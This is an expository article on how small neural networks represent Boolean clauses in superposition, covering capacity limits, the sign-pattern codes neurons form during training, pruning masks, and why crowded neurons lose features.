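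These networks share neurons heavily but never accurately compute more features than they have neurons. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't really achieve superposition. They also report that networks trained on smaller clauses can handle many more clauses, so one clause per neuron is not a general limit.

### How many codes fit?

Adler and colleagues explain the breaking point with a short calculation. Take a network with j hidden neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses.

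About half the neurons are positive, and about half the weights on those neurons are positive. The share of positive weights can't rise much further, because a neuron with positive weights on every input would respond equally to four variables from one clause and to four from different clauses. The positive neurons therefore have about

(j/2) × (ℓ/2) = jℓ/4

positive weights between them. Each 4P code uses four, which leaves room for jℓ/16 codes, or

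jℓ/(16k)

per clause. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses the result is 1,024/512 = 2, almost exactly what the trained networks had.

The table gives the estimate for 32 inputs. The last row is the expected number of 4P codes per clause if every sign were an independent coin toss. Each of the j/2 positive neurons would then have a 1/16 chance of getting four positive signs, so the expected number is j/32 regardless of the number of clauses.

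| Clauses | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| random signs, any number of clauses | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

With 32 inputs, the estimate is 2 when there are as many clauses as neurons. This accounts for the onset of error at all three sizes, but the match between clauses and neurons depends on having 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, the estimate would fall to 2 only when there were twice as many clauses as neurons. The experiment didn't test whether the onset would move this way, because it always used 32 inputs.

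The last rows of the table reveal a problem. The estimate falls below the number from random signs when

jℓ/(16k) < j/32, that is, when k > 2ℓ.

With 128 clauses and 32 neurons, the supposed upper limit is half a code per clause. Coin tosses would produce a whole one, so this can't be a true upper limit.

With 32 clauses and 32 variables, each variable appears in four clauses on average, so a single positive weight can belong to several codes. Counting four separate weights for every code is therefore a mistake. Adler and colleagues know about this overlap but treat it as small enough to ignore, which is reasonable when there are few clauses but becomes less so as their number grows.

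Their own data show the effect. At 64 clauses, where the estimate equals the coin-toss figure, trained networks had about 1.7 to 2 times as many 4P codes as random ones, depending on their size. They also trained a network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons to detect four consecutive ones in a string. This task amounts to 125 clauses, and neighbouring clauses share three variables. The network had 12.8 codes per clause, more than the 8.2 the estimate allows. A run of five positive weights contains two codes, but the estimate counts eight weights for them.

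So jℓ/(16k) is a useful estimate for random clauses when there are not too many of them, but networks can exceed it. Finding a strict limit would require counting how many of the actual clauses one choice of positive weights can cover.

### The general limit

Adler and Shavit had earlier proved a limit that doesn't depend on the coding scheme, by counting how many different tasks a network's parameters can specify.

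Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs, with different parameter values for different lists. A given set of M ANDs can be put in M! orders, and each order is a different task, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M. A network of n neurons per layer, with a constant number of n × n weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight, has on the order of n² bits. It follows that M can grow no faster than

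n²/log n.

There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 ANDs, so specifying one ordering takes about 8,530 bits. A single 32 × 32 matrix with 8 bits per weight holds 8,192 bits, so it can't cover every ordering. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons raises the limit about 3.6 times.

The proof uses inputs with only two active variables, and it still holds when the network makes errors, as long as the network is right on more than half of the inputs considered. If the network only has to produce the right set of outputs, in any sequence, the proven limit with errors allowed loosens to the order of n².

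A network built for one fixed task can do better than this limit, which applies to an architecture that must handle every list. Shi and colleagues compare the limit with a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes all pairwise ANDs of d inputs (Universal-AND). Each neuron takes a random subset of the inputs and is active when at least two of them are true. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that there are too few neurons to compute each pair separately, but sparse inputs let unrelated pairs reuse the same weights. The number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log d, but for a million inputs that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ before any constants, so the advantage is theoretical at realistic sizes.

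Adler and Shavit also show that their limit is nearly attainable. They construct a network that computes any list of M pairwise ANDs exactly, using on the order of √M · log M neurons. (Their abstract puts the logarithm inside the square root, a slightly better result than the body of the paper claims.) A layer of n neurons can therefore handle roughly n²/log² n features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this near-quadratic capacity to the thresholding after each stage. A different construction by Hänni and colleagues, which keeps approximate values and corrects them periodically, emulates circuits of width about n^(3/2).

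Adler and Shavit's construction needs many more neurons when its inputs are less sparse. If v of the m input variables can be active at once, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order v · 2ᵛ · log m. The v · 2ᵛ part is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten.

The number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n, but the neurons can compute far fewer, because the weights must encode which inputs go into which feature.

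The packing estimate is also a count of weights, and it grows in a similar way. With two codes per clause, a network with n inputs and n neurons has room for n²/32 clauses. By this estimate, the experiments were limited to about one clause per neuron because the inputs were held at 32 while the hidden layer grew. Nobody has tested whether two codes per clause would still be enough in a much larger network. The proof counts bits in the weights rather than neurons, but the number of neurons may matter too. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports less interference when the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons.

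### Does training find codes for more features than neurons?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a network with 50 hidden neurons that must apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues first reported that such a network beat the obvious strategy of computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an accidental linear mixing of the features in the task. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

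Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the clean task. With squared error as the loss, the network dropped half the features. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network handled all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

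They also tested whether a feature's code determines its output. They took the activity that one feature produced on its own code and placed it on the neurons of another feature's code. In every pair they tried, the strongest output moved to the second feature. This is better evidence that the output depends on the code than a pattern in the weights would be. The outputs had only about 81% of the correct slope, so fitting in twice as many features as neurons reduced accuracy.

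Finding a readable feature in a network is weaker evidence that the network learned it. Hänni and colleagues proved that every pairwise AND can be read out of a suitable random network before any training, if the network is wide enough. Random signs also give one in 16 positive neurons a 4P pattern. The patterns in the Boolean experiments are evidence of learning because they appear more often than they would by chance.

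### When the codes form

Adler and colleagues also tracked the sign patterns during training, in ten runs with 32 neurons and four clauses. The starting signs were random, so the most common pattern was 2P2N (two positive and two negative weights), at 6/16 of cases.

On the positive neurons, 4P codes multiplied before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and stopped increasing after the second. The negative neurons took longer, keeping many 2P2N patterns at first and later replacing much of them with 3N1P. The error disappeared only after that replacement, so 4P codes alone were not enough for this task. Adler and colleagues put the error at around 55% when the positive neurons had already settled. Guessing would get 50% wrong on such balanced data, so the figure may be a loss rather than a share of wrong answers.

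The starting signs may partly explain this order. A 2P2N pattern is one sign change away from 3N1P, so the negative neurons start with many patterns that are almost right. On the positive neurons, 1/16 of the neuron–clause pairs start as 4P and another 4/16 are one sign change away. With 16 positive neurons, each clause starts with about one complete 4P code and four that need one sign change.

Most of these candidates had room to develop because there were only four clauses on 32 neurons. When there are more clauses, several promising candidates can start on the same neuron, and Bebchuk and Shavit found that training disproportionately rejects candidates on the more crowded neurons.

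## What happens to features on a crowded neuron during training?

To find out which candidates training rejects, Bebchuk and Shavit tracked sites (pairings of one neuron with one clause) from the random starting weights to the end of training. Their May 2026 preprint is mainly about pruning, so some of its terms come from that field.

### The task and the embedding

The networks again learn formulas with four-variable clauses. Most of the examples have 16 or 32 hidden neurons and 8 or 16 clauses. Some clauses share variables in the run that Bebchuk and Shavit illustrate in most detail, although they call the task read-once, meaning that each variable belongs to only one clause. Runs with 16 clauses must also share variables, because 16 separate four-variable clauses would need 64 inputs, more than these networks have. Sharing affects crowding because one positive weight can then help several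 near-codes on the same neuron.

The matrix that scrambles the inputs, called the embedding or C₀, stands in for the earlier layers of a deeper network:

x′ = C₀x, then z = W₂ ReLU(W₁x′ + b₁) + b₂.

In some runs C₀ is fixed, either as a random matrix or as a Hadamard matrix, which contains only +1 and −1 and has rows at right angles to one another. In others the network learns C₀ along with its other weights. Either way, W₁x′ equals W₁C₀x, so a neuron's weights on the original variables are in the product

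C₁ = W₁C₀.

Reading W₁ can be misleading. For example, with four variables, the Hadamard matrix could have the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). A neuron with the row (−½, ½, ½, ½) in W₁ appears to have three positive weights and one negative, but its row in C₁ is (1, −1, −1, −1), a 3N1P code. A neuron with the row (1, 0, 0, 0) in W₁ looks like it has a single input, but its row in C₁ is (1, 1, 1, 1), a 4P code. In the trained networks, Bebchuk and Shavit saw no structure in W₁, but they could see the codes in C₁.

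### Distance and margin

Each site has a local vector u, the four entries of C₁ where that neuron meets that clause. Let T be the set of usable patterns: just (+, +, +, +) on a positive neuron, and the four versions of 3N1P on a negative one. Bebchuk and Shavit define

d(u, T) = min over t in T of the number of positions r with tᵣuᵣ < τ,

m(u, T) = max over t in T of the smallest tᵣuᵣ.

The distance d counts sign defects, where the local vector disagrees with the nearest usable pattern. A weight with the right sign also counts as a defect if its size is below the threshold τ. A site at distance 0 has a code, and a site at distance 0 or 1 is a near-code. The margin m is the size of the weakest weight if all the signs are right, and it is negative if any sign is wrong. The margin distinguishes stable codes from those that a small change could destroy.

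The table works this out for a few local vectors, with τ set to 0.05.

| Local vector | Type of neuron | Distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3) | positive | 1 | −0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | positive | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | positive | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.8, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3) | negative | 2 | −0.5 |

A neuron's load is the number of codes or near-codes on it. Random starting weights already produce many. If only the signs of the weights mattered, near-codes would make up 5/16 of the sites on positive neurons, as before, and 11/16 of the sites on negative neurons (4/16 for 3N1P, 6/16 for 2P2N and 1/16 for four negative weights). With 8 clauses, a typical positive neuron would start with about 2.5 near-codes and a typical negative neuron with about 5.5.

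### Masks and lottery tickets

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, usually the smallest, and the mask records which weights to keep. Rewinding returns the kept weights to their values from before training, or early in it. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin reported that a network pruned and rewound this way can often learn the task about as well as the full network did. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can learn the task on their own from their starting values. Bebchuk and Shavit prune only W₁. Their reference mask, the oracle, keeps the weights that are largest after the full, or dense, network has finished training. They then check whether this mask supports each site, meaning that the kept weights contribute enough to the right pattern there.

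In their illustrated run, the mask keeps a quarter of the weights in W₁. Accuracy changes as follows:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| full network, trained | 97.8% |
| trained weights, mask applied | 72.5% |
| starting weights, mask applied, no retraining | 85.6% |
| the same after retraining | 96.3% |

Deleting weights can create codes even when the remaining weights are untrained, as in the third row, because a mask on W₁ changes every entry of a neuron's row in C₁. Suppose a positive neuron starts with the row (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3) in W₁. With the Hadamard matrix above, its local vector is (1.2, 0.8, 1.0, −0.6), one defect away from 4P. If the mask keeps only the largest weight, the local vector becomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), an exact 4P code. In the illustrated run, the number of codes rose in this way when Bebchuk and Shavit applied the mask to the starting weights.

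Masks can also do damage in C₁. A workshop paper by Kong, Adler and Shavit, *The Feature-Space Alignment Hypothesis for Neural Network Sparsity*, reports that under ordinary pruning, accuracy collapses at the point where the feature-space weights diverge from those of the full network. A mask's value also depends on its original starting weights. When Bebchuk and Shavit kept the oracle mask but drew new random starting weights, the mask lost part of its advantage over other masks.

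### Which near-codes survive

Bebchuk and Shavit divide the sites of the full network into four groups and track the distance and margin of each through training. Sites in the first group have the mask's support and end as codes, moving steadily to distance 0 and a positive margin. Sites in the second group also have the mask's support but never become exact codes. The third group are late recruits, which aren't obvious candidates early on but then quickly become exact codes. Sites in the fourth group start close to a code and may be near-codes at one point in training, but they don't keep the improvement.

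Support is assigned after training, because the oracle mask comes from the final weights. It can't have caused anything during training, and nobody could have used it at the start to predict which sites would become codes. Comparing survivors with failures is more informative within the supported sites. Among these, the sites that became codes started closer to their target pattern than those that failed, and they were still closer after one pass through the training data.

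Bebchuk and Shavit report that in the full network with 32 neurons, 39% of all sites were near-codes at the start, compared with 59% of the sites that ended as codes. These figures are averages over five random seeds and three embeddings. With 16 neurons, the figures were 38% and 61%.

A little arithmetic turns this into odds. Near-codes make up 39% of sites and produce 59% of the final codes, while the other 61% of sites produce 41%. A near-code is therefore about 2.3 times as likely to become a code as a site that starts further away:

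(0.594 / 0.389) ÷ (0.406 / 0.611) ≈ 2.3.

That is a real advantage, but far from a guarantee. Bebchuk and Shavit describe closeness as necessary but not sufficient, yet about 41% of the final codes in their own figures started with two or more defects, which contradicts "necessary". They reply that recruited codes still fit their account, because some codes can form only after other neurons have dropped competing candidates. This may be right, but it is an interpretation of the order of events. It also makes the account harder to refute, since it now allows codes to form at both promising and unpromising sites.

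The share of near-codes that fail depends on the number of clauses. These networks ended with about 105 codes, of which roughly 63 had started as near-codes. With 8 clauses, there would be 256 sites and about 100 initial near-codes, so about 37% of them would have failed. With 16 clauses, the same figures imply that 69% failed. So near-codes are often rejected, even before taking crowding into account.

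Other work also finds that the starting weights influence what a neuron comes to represent. *Feature Purification* (2020) studies how networks learn features under adversarial training. In its theory, a neuron that starts with a large enough advantage for one feature grows towards that feature faster than towards any other. If there are slightly more neurons than features, every feature has at least one neuron with such a start. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar competition in networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime. These networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies, and a neuron's initial state determines which frequency comes to dominate it.

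In both results, one feature or frequency comes to dominate a neuron, whereas neurons in the Boolean networks keep several codes. The two results support the claim about head starts but provide little evidence about crowding. In the analysis of modular addition, the equations for the different frequencies are fully decoupled, so one frequency wins by growing faster, without slowing the others.

### Rejection and load

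Bebchuk and Shavit found that, among sites that began as plausible candidates, failures were concentrated on neurons with higher load. The more near-codes a neuron had, the more likely each one was to be rejected, so two equally close candidates can have different chances of rejection depending on what else is on their neurons. Crowded neurons would have more failures in total even if this chance were constant, because they have more near-codes that can fail. If every near-code had a 30% chance of failing, a neuron with four would have 1.2 failures on average and a neuron with eight would have 2.4.

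Bebchuk and Shavit plot this relation and describe its direction, but in the text they don't give rejection rates for light or heavy loads, or estimate how much load improves a prediction that already uses distance. So far the result seems to rest on this one preprint, without independent replication.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides indirect support from a different task. Every neuron in its trained network ended up with 10 to 12 features. If each feature's five to seven neurons had been chosen at random, about a quarter of the neurons would have had fewer than 8 features or more than 14. Training therefore probably evened out the load, as one would expect if crowded neurons tended to shed features. However, the published comparison covers only the finished codes, so it doesn't show whether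 promising sites failed during training.

The larger problem is that Bebchuk and Shavit observed load but did not manipulate it, so crowded neurons may differ from others in ways that also make sites fail. For example, a positive neuron that starts with mostly positive weights will have many near-codes, but it will also have a high total on almost every input, whichever clauses are involved. Negative neurons also start with about twice as many near-codes as positive ones, as calculated above, so if an analysis pools the two types, its crowded neurons will mostly be negative. Near-codes arise easily on negative neurons and may fail more often for that reason alone.

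An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by placing the same local vector on several neurons of the same type, varying only the number of near-codes for other clauses, and training each version. Bebchuk and Shavit did not run this experiment. Their result shows that load is associated with rejection in these networks, and competition between features is a plausible explanation.

A site counts as rejected if it doesn't match a 4P or 3N1P pattern at the end of training, but it can still be useful. For example, a positive neuron with the local vector (0.8, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3) has no 4P code, yet the clause still adds 1.5 to the neuron's total when all four variables are true. Bebchuk and Shavit treat the other sign patterns in their pruned networks, such as 3P1N, 2P2N and 4N, as additional structure. Some rejected sites may therefore have become weaker or less standard contributors instead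 of disappearing.

### When a code turns up on another neuron

The illustrated run with a quarter of the weights has the most concrete example of crowding. After masking and rewinding, neuron 2 had a 4P code for the clause made of variables 2, 5, 7 and 12. If that code had stayed, neuron 2 would have ended with four 4P codes. By the end of retraining it had three, and the code for this clause was on neuron 5.

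Bebchuk and Shavit say that training moved the code to keep neuron 2 from being overloaded. In this move, gradient descent adjusts the weights at both neurons, so the pattern breaks up at one and forms at the other. The example comes from retraining a pruned network with most of W₁ fixed at zero, whereas they measured the effect of load in the full network. One hand-picked case can illustrate the idea, but it can't establish that the fourth code would have done any harm on neuron 2.

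Because a code can move to another neuron, recovery was measured in two ways. Same-site recovery requires a code from the full network to reappear on the same neuron after pruning and retraining. Family recovery requires only that the same clause have the same pattern on any neuron. (For 3N1P, the positive weight must be on the same variable.) At 75% sparsity, where the mask removes three quarters of W₁, family recovery was consistently higher than same-site recovery for learned, random and Hadamard embeddings and for networks with no mixing. The gap was especially large when there were many clauses.

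Part of that gap follows from the definitions. Every same-site recovery also counts as a family recovery, so the second figure can never be lower, and family recovery gives each code many more chances. Suppose that a network has 16 positive neurons with random signs. A given clause would have a 4P code on one particular neuron about 6% of the time, but on at least one of the 16 about 64% of the time:

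1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.64.

High family recovery is therefore weak evidence that a network has preserved anything, unless it clearly exceeds this kind of baseline. The location of a code isn't arbitrary, either. In a test with half the weights removed, the network recovered about 53% of the original codes on the same neurons when the mask was derived from the full network, compared with 20% when the mask was random.

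Still, the distinction explains how a clause can survive when many of its sites fail. With 16 positive neurons, four of a clause's roughly five initial 4P near-codes could fail and the clause would still have a code. More than one arrangement can work well, since in the illustrated run the full network and the retrained one reached similar accuracy with quite different sets of codes. A network needs a combination of sites that gives every clause enough signal, so it doesn't necessarily lose a feature when one site rejects it.

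### Predicting codes early in training

If distance matters, one should be able to use it to find useful weights before training has finished. Bebchuk and Shavit tested this with probes, rules that rank the sites early in training. One rule uses the current distance and margin, another uses how a site has moved since the start, and a third combines them into the score

S = z(−d) + z(m) + z(Δd) + z(Δm).

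Here Δd is the drop in distance since the start and Δm is the rise in margin. The function z puts the four quantities on a common scale by measuring how far each is from its average over all sites in the run. A site scores highly if it is close to a code, has a large margin and has improved on both. The score includes Δd and Δm because a site can be close to a code at one moment and drift away later.

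To test a ranking, they turned it into a mask by taking the highest-ranked sites and keeping the weights in W₁ that contribute most to the pattern at each, until every neuron had reached its limit. Then they rewound the network, retrained it, measured its accuracy and counted its exact codes. They repeated this with 16 and 32 neurons, with 8, 16 and 32 clauses, and with masks that removed between 50% and 90% of the weights. The rankings came from six points in training between epochs 0 and 20.

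The rules based on C₁ did better in most comparisons with methods that score individual weights, including the established methods SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. The strongest competitor kept the weights that were largest at the same point in training. The C₁ rules were only slightly more accurate than this method but recovered substantially more exact codes. Their advantage was clearest early in training. Later, keeping the largest weights gave about the same accuracy, probably because training had by then enlarged the weights that the codes depend on.

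Some of the best masks were also less similar to the oracle mask than weaker ones were. Several sets of weights can produce similar codes in C₁, so the oracle mask is one of many that work.

Each weight in W₁ affects every variable that a neuron receives, so choosing good sites doesn't settle which weights to keep. With the Hadamard matrix used above, raising a neuron's second weight by 0.1 raises its weights on variables 1 and 3 and lowers those on variables 2 and 4, all by 0.1. In a larger network, it also changes the local vectors of all the other clauses on that neuron, so a mask that helps one site can spoil another. When Bebchuk and Shavit tried other ways of turning the same rankings into masks, accuracy changed little, but the number of exact codes changed a good deal.

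These probes support the account's claims about distance and movement, but they don't test its claims about crowding, because the score has no term for load. They also evaluate whole masks by retraining, so they don't measure how often the score is right about a single site. A more direct test would take sites with equal distance and margin early in training and check whether the load of their neurons helps predict which ones fail.

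## Why would gradient descent reject a feature from a crowded neuron?

Interference is the obvious candidate for why a heavily loaded neuron rejects features. A neuron with many codes is active on many examples where it shouldn't be, and gradient descent corrects each error by lowering weights and a bias that the codes depend on. The calculation below shows how this could lead to rejection in an idealised neuron, but nobody has reported measuring the effect in a trained network.

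### How often a crowded neuron is wrong

In an example formula with 8 clauses and 32 variables, each variable appears in one clause. A positive neuron has weight 1 on every variable of q clauses, weight 0 on the rest and a bias of −3. It therefore has q perfect 4P codes and is active when at least four of the variables in those q clauses are true.

As in the training data of Adler and colleagues, a false example has three true variables from one clause (the broken clause) plus one to three "strays" from other clauses. If the neuron has a code for the broken clause, the three true variables bring its total to exactly 0, and any stray with weight 1 then activates it. A single stray can be any of the 28 variables in the other clauses, and 4(q − 1) of those have weight 1. The probability of a false firing is therefore

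4(q − 1)/28 = (q − 1)/7.

| Codes on the neuron | One stray | Two strays | Three strays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/7 (14%) | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 2/7 (29%) | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 3/7 (43%) | 68% | 83% |

If the neuron has no code for the broken clause, it stays inactive. A neuron with more codes is therefore exposed to more kinds of false example, and it is wrong more often on each kind. Across all false examples with one stray, its error rate is q(q − 1)/56, which is 4% for two codes and 21% for four.

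Trained neurons don't fit this description exactly. About half their weights are negative, so some strays lower the total. Their thresholds can also be softer, so even a neuron with a single code may activate on false examples.

On negative neurons, the errors are reversed. The 3N1P neuron described earlier, with weights +2, −1, −1 and −1, is inactive when its whole clause is true. If the neuron has q such codes, a stray with weight +2 can activate it on a true example, so that the neuron wrongly adds evidence for "false". Each code has only one positive variable, so a single stray does this with probability (q − 1)/28, a quarter of the 4P figure. Strays with negative weights can instead keep the neuron inactive on a false example. Load could therefore matter on both types of neuron, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on each.

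### What a false firing does to the weights

Bebchuk and Shavit train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that compares the network's probability p of "true" with the label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If an active neuron has output weight v, a step of plain gradient descent changes its incoming weights and bias by

Δwᵢ = −η(p − y)v xᵢ and Δb = −η(p − y)v.

On a false example, the bias and the weight of every true variable each fall by ηpv. If the example has one stray, three of those weights belong to the broken clause and one belongs to the stray's clause. The lower bias also affects codes whose variables are all false in that example.

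Suppose the neuron has codes for clauses A, B and C, with weights of 1 on A and B but only 0.8 on C. With a bias of −3, its output is 1 when A is true and 0.2 when C is true. If each false firing lowers the active weights and the bias by 0.05, and we ignore true examples for now, four false firings that mix A and B lower the bias to −3.2. The neuron then no longer responds to C, even though the weights on C haven't changed.

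The neuron still responds to some false examples that involve C. The weights on A now average 0.9, so three variables from C and one from A give 2.4 + 0.9 − 3.2 = 0.1. False examples can keep lowering the weights on C, while a true example with only C's variables has no effect because the ReLU has zero gradient there. The code that clears the threshold by the least fails first, and the examples most likely to restore it then no longer change the weights. If the weights on C keep falling, one drops below τ and the site no longer counts as a code.

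The explanation above simplifies training in two ways. Bebchuk and Shavit used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps according to its recent gradients, so real steps would not all be equal. They also trained W₁ rather than C₁. With a fixed Hadamard embedding, plain gradient descent on W₁ changes C₁ as described above, up to a constant factor, but other embeddings mix the changes.

Some independent evidence suggests that the bias influences how many features a neuron keeps. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares networks that start with negative biases with networks trained with a penalty on neuron activity. The networks with negative starting biases reached about the same task loss as the best penalised network, and their neurons were about as specialised. Unlike the penalty, the starting bias changes only the route that training takes, not which solutions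 have the lowest loss.

The biases that Adler and colleagues measured fit this account less well. In networks with few clauses, nearly all positive neurons had negative biases, as the account requires. Beyond about 15 to 20 clauses, more and more of them had positive biases, at all three network sizes. If false firings simply accumulated in the bias, positive biases should become rarer as clauses are added. Those neurons may use negative weights to suppress false firings, in which case the shared bias matters less than the example suggests.

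### Why it matters which clauses other neurons cover

Examples where A is true have the opposite effect. If the neuron is active, its bias and its weights on A each rise by η(1 − p)v, so the increase depends on how much error the whole network still makes on A.

The two pushes can be compared for a weight on A in the idealised neuron. Use only examples with exactly four true variables, half of them true and half false. One example in 16 is a true example of A. False firings that involve this particular weight are (q − 1)/7 times as common: in three quarters of them A is the broken clause, and in the rest the variable is the stray. The average change per example is

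(ηv/16) × [e_A − e_F(q − 1)/7],

where e_A is the average of 1 − p on true examples of A, and e_F is the average of p on the false firings.

An untrained network gives p of about 1/2 on every input, so e_A and e_F are equal and the bracket is positive for up to seven codes. Even a crowded neuron therefore strengthens its codes early in training. This changes once the network handles A well, because e_A shrinks. Suppose each neuron with a code for A adds 1 to the network's output before that output becomes a probability, and nothing else contributes. Then e_A is 0.27 with one such neuron, 0.047 with three and 0.007 with five. The table gives the bracket's value when e_F is 0.2.

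| Codes on the neuron | One neuron signals A | Three neurons signal A | Five neurons signal A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 2 | +0.24 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 3 | +0.21 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 4 | +0.18 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

When three neurons signal A, the code grows on a neuron with two codes and shrinks on a neuron with three, although the sites are identical. Bebchuk and Shavit observed this pattern. When only one neuron signals A, the code grows even on the most crowded neuron in the table, which would explain how a network can reject many sites for a clause without losing the clause.

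The downward push depends on e_F, which is an error of the whole network. If negative neurons cancel the false evidence, p is close to 0 on those examples and there is almost no downward push, however often the crowded neuron is active. Adler and colleagues' network with eight pairs of variables did cancel false evidence, and its neurons kept heavily overlapping codes. A high load should therefore lead to rejection only when the rest of the network doesn't fully correct the resulting error.

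### Too many positive weights

A simpler explanation is that a neuron with many near-codes started with too many positive weights. Trained networks end with about half their weights positive, but the starting signs are random, so some neurons begin with a larger share. If 60% of a positive neuron's weights are positive, which is not unusual with 32 random signs, it has an average of 3.8 near-codes for 8 clauses, compared with 2.5 at an even split. If training moves the share back towards half, the neurons with the most near-codes would tend to lose the most.

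On this account, load predicts rejection only because it reflects the number of positive weights. One could test this by comparing neurons with equal numbers of positive weights but different loads. If load still predicted rejection, the excess of positive weights couldn't be the whole explanation. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because in the false-firing calculation a stray only needs a positive weight, whether or not that weight is part of a code.

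A cleaner test would be to change the data by adding 16 variables that belong to no clause, starting their weights at zero and drawing every stray from them. Variables from different clauses would then never be true together, so two codes could not jointly cause a false firing, and the starting weights on the clauses would be unchanged. If interference is the cause, load should stop mattering, whereas if the cause is a general drift towards half, crowded neurons should keep losing near-codes. If the drift also disappeared, it was probably a consequence of interference.

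### Competition across the whole layer

Neurons also compete for the same remaining error. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes this for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. Every neuron's gradient contains the same residual, the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. Neurons that start out better aligned with the task get larger updates. As they improve the output, the residual shrinks for every neuron, and weight decay comes to dominate the updates to neurons that lag behind.

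Göring and colleagues tested the idea on sparse parity, a task in which the answer is the product of a few inputs, in this case four out of 35. Only 9 of the network's 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the answer, and those 9 had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the others. A mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of the other neurons with its average, predicted when learning would begin but badly underestimated the improvement that followed. When the researchers added a separate learned weight scale for each input, the theory closely matched the trained networks. This supports the idea that input selection is self-reinforcing. It is weaker evidence for the step-by-step explanation involving residuals, because the theory describes the weights after training and not how they developed.

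The residual already appears in the calculation above, as e_A. On its own, competition for it predicts that a near-code fails when other neurons already signal its clause, regardless of what else is on its own neuron. The link with load would then need a further cause, such as crowded neurons being less well aligned with each of their clauses. Competition and interference should also produce different failures. A near-code that only loses its gradient stalls, or shrinks if there is weight decay, whereas interference pushes its weights away from the pattern. Bebchuk and Shavit found that some sites approach a code and then drift away, which looks more like interference. But their sites also share the weights in W₁, so changes made for one clause could move the weights for another.

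One could separate the two causes by extending the experiment that varies the load around a fixed near-code. The extended version would also plant finished codes for the same clause, A, on zero, two or four of the other neurons. If competition for the residual is the cause, only the planted codes should have an effect. If interference is the cause, load should have an effect too, and by the formula above, that effect should be most visible when other neurons already cover A well.

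The splitting procedure in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* suggests another version. It copies a neuron and divides the inputs among the copies, either at random or with each clause's inputs kept together. Splitting one crowded neuron by clause early in training would give its codes separate totals and biases without adding a new code for A. If near-codes then survived more often, competition for the residual could hardly explain it.

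### Features that share a neuron by accident

In other networks, features that land on the same neuron stay there even though plenty of neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report from 2023. Their network reproduces n features through m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. It computes ReLU(WWᵀx), where row Wᵢ holds feature i's weights on the m neurons. The network has no biases, and its hidden neurons have no ReLU. Each training example contains exactly one feature, and an L1 penalty encourages sparse activity by adding λ times the absolute value of each neuron's activity to the loss.

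Up to constant factors, training changes the weights of feature i by

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢ − Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ), summed over every other feature j.

The first term lengthens Wᵢ until it has length 1, the second pushes it away from features it positively overlaps with, and the third pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate.

Leave the middle term aside for a moment. The first term pushes a weight up in proportion to its size, but the penalty pulls all weights down equally. Weights with absolute value above

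θ = λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²)

grow, and smaller ones shrink. As |Wᵢ| approaches 1, the threshold θ rises. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.1 when |Wᵢ|² is 0.9 and 0.5 when |Wᵢ|² is 0.98. Fewer and fewer weights stay above it until one neuron has the whole feature. By default, the winner is the neuron on which the feature had its largest weight at the start.

Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) collisions are to be expected. What happens next depends on the signs:

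- If the two weights have opposite signs, their overlap is negative and the ReLU in the middle term makes it zero. Nothing pushes the features apart. One feature makes the neuron's activity positive, the other makes it negative, and the output layer can tell them apart.
- If the signs are the same, each feature pushes the other's weight down. Weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on the shared neuron get pushes of 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. The smaller weight gets the larger push, and one or both features lose the neuron.

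Half of the collisions should therefore last, leaving about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 neurons out of 256, 16 out of 1,024 or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Adding neurons reduces these collisions slowly, since m has to approach n² before they become rare.

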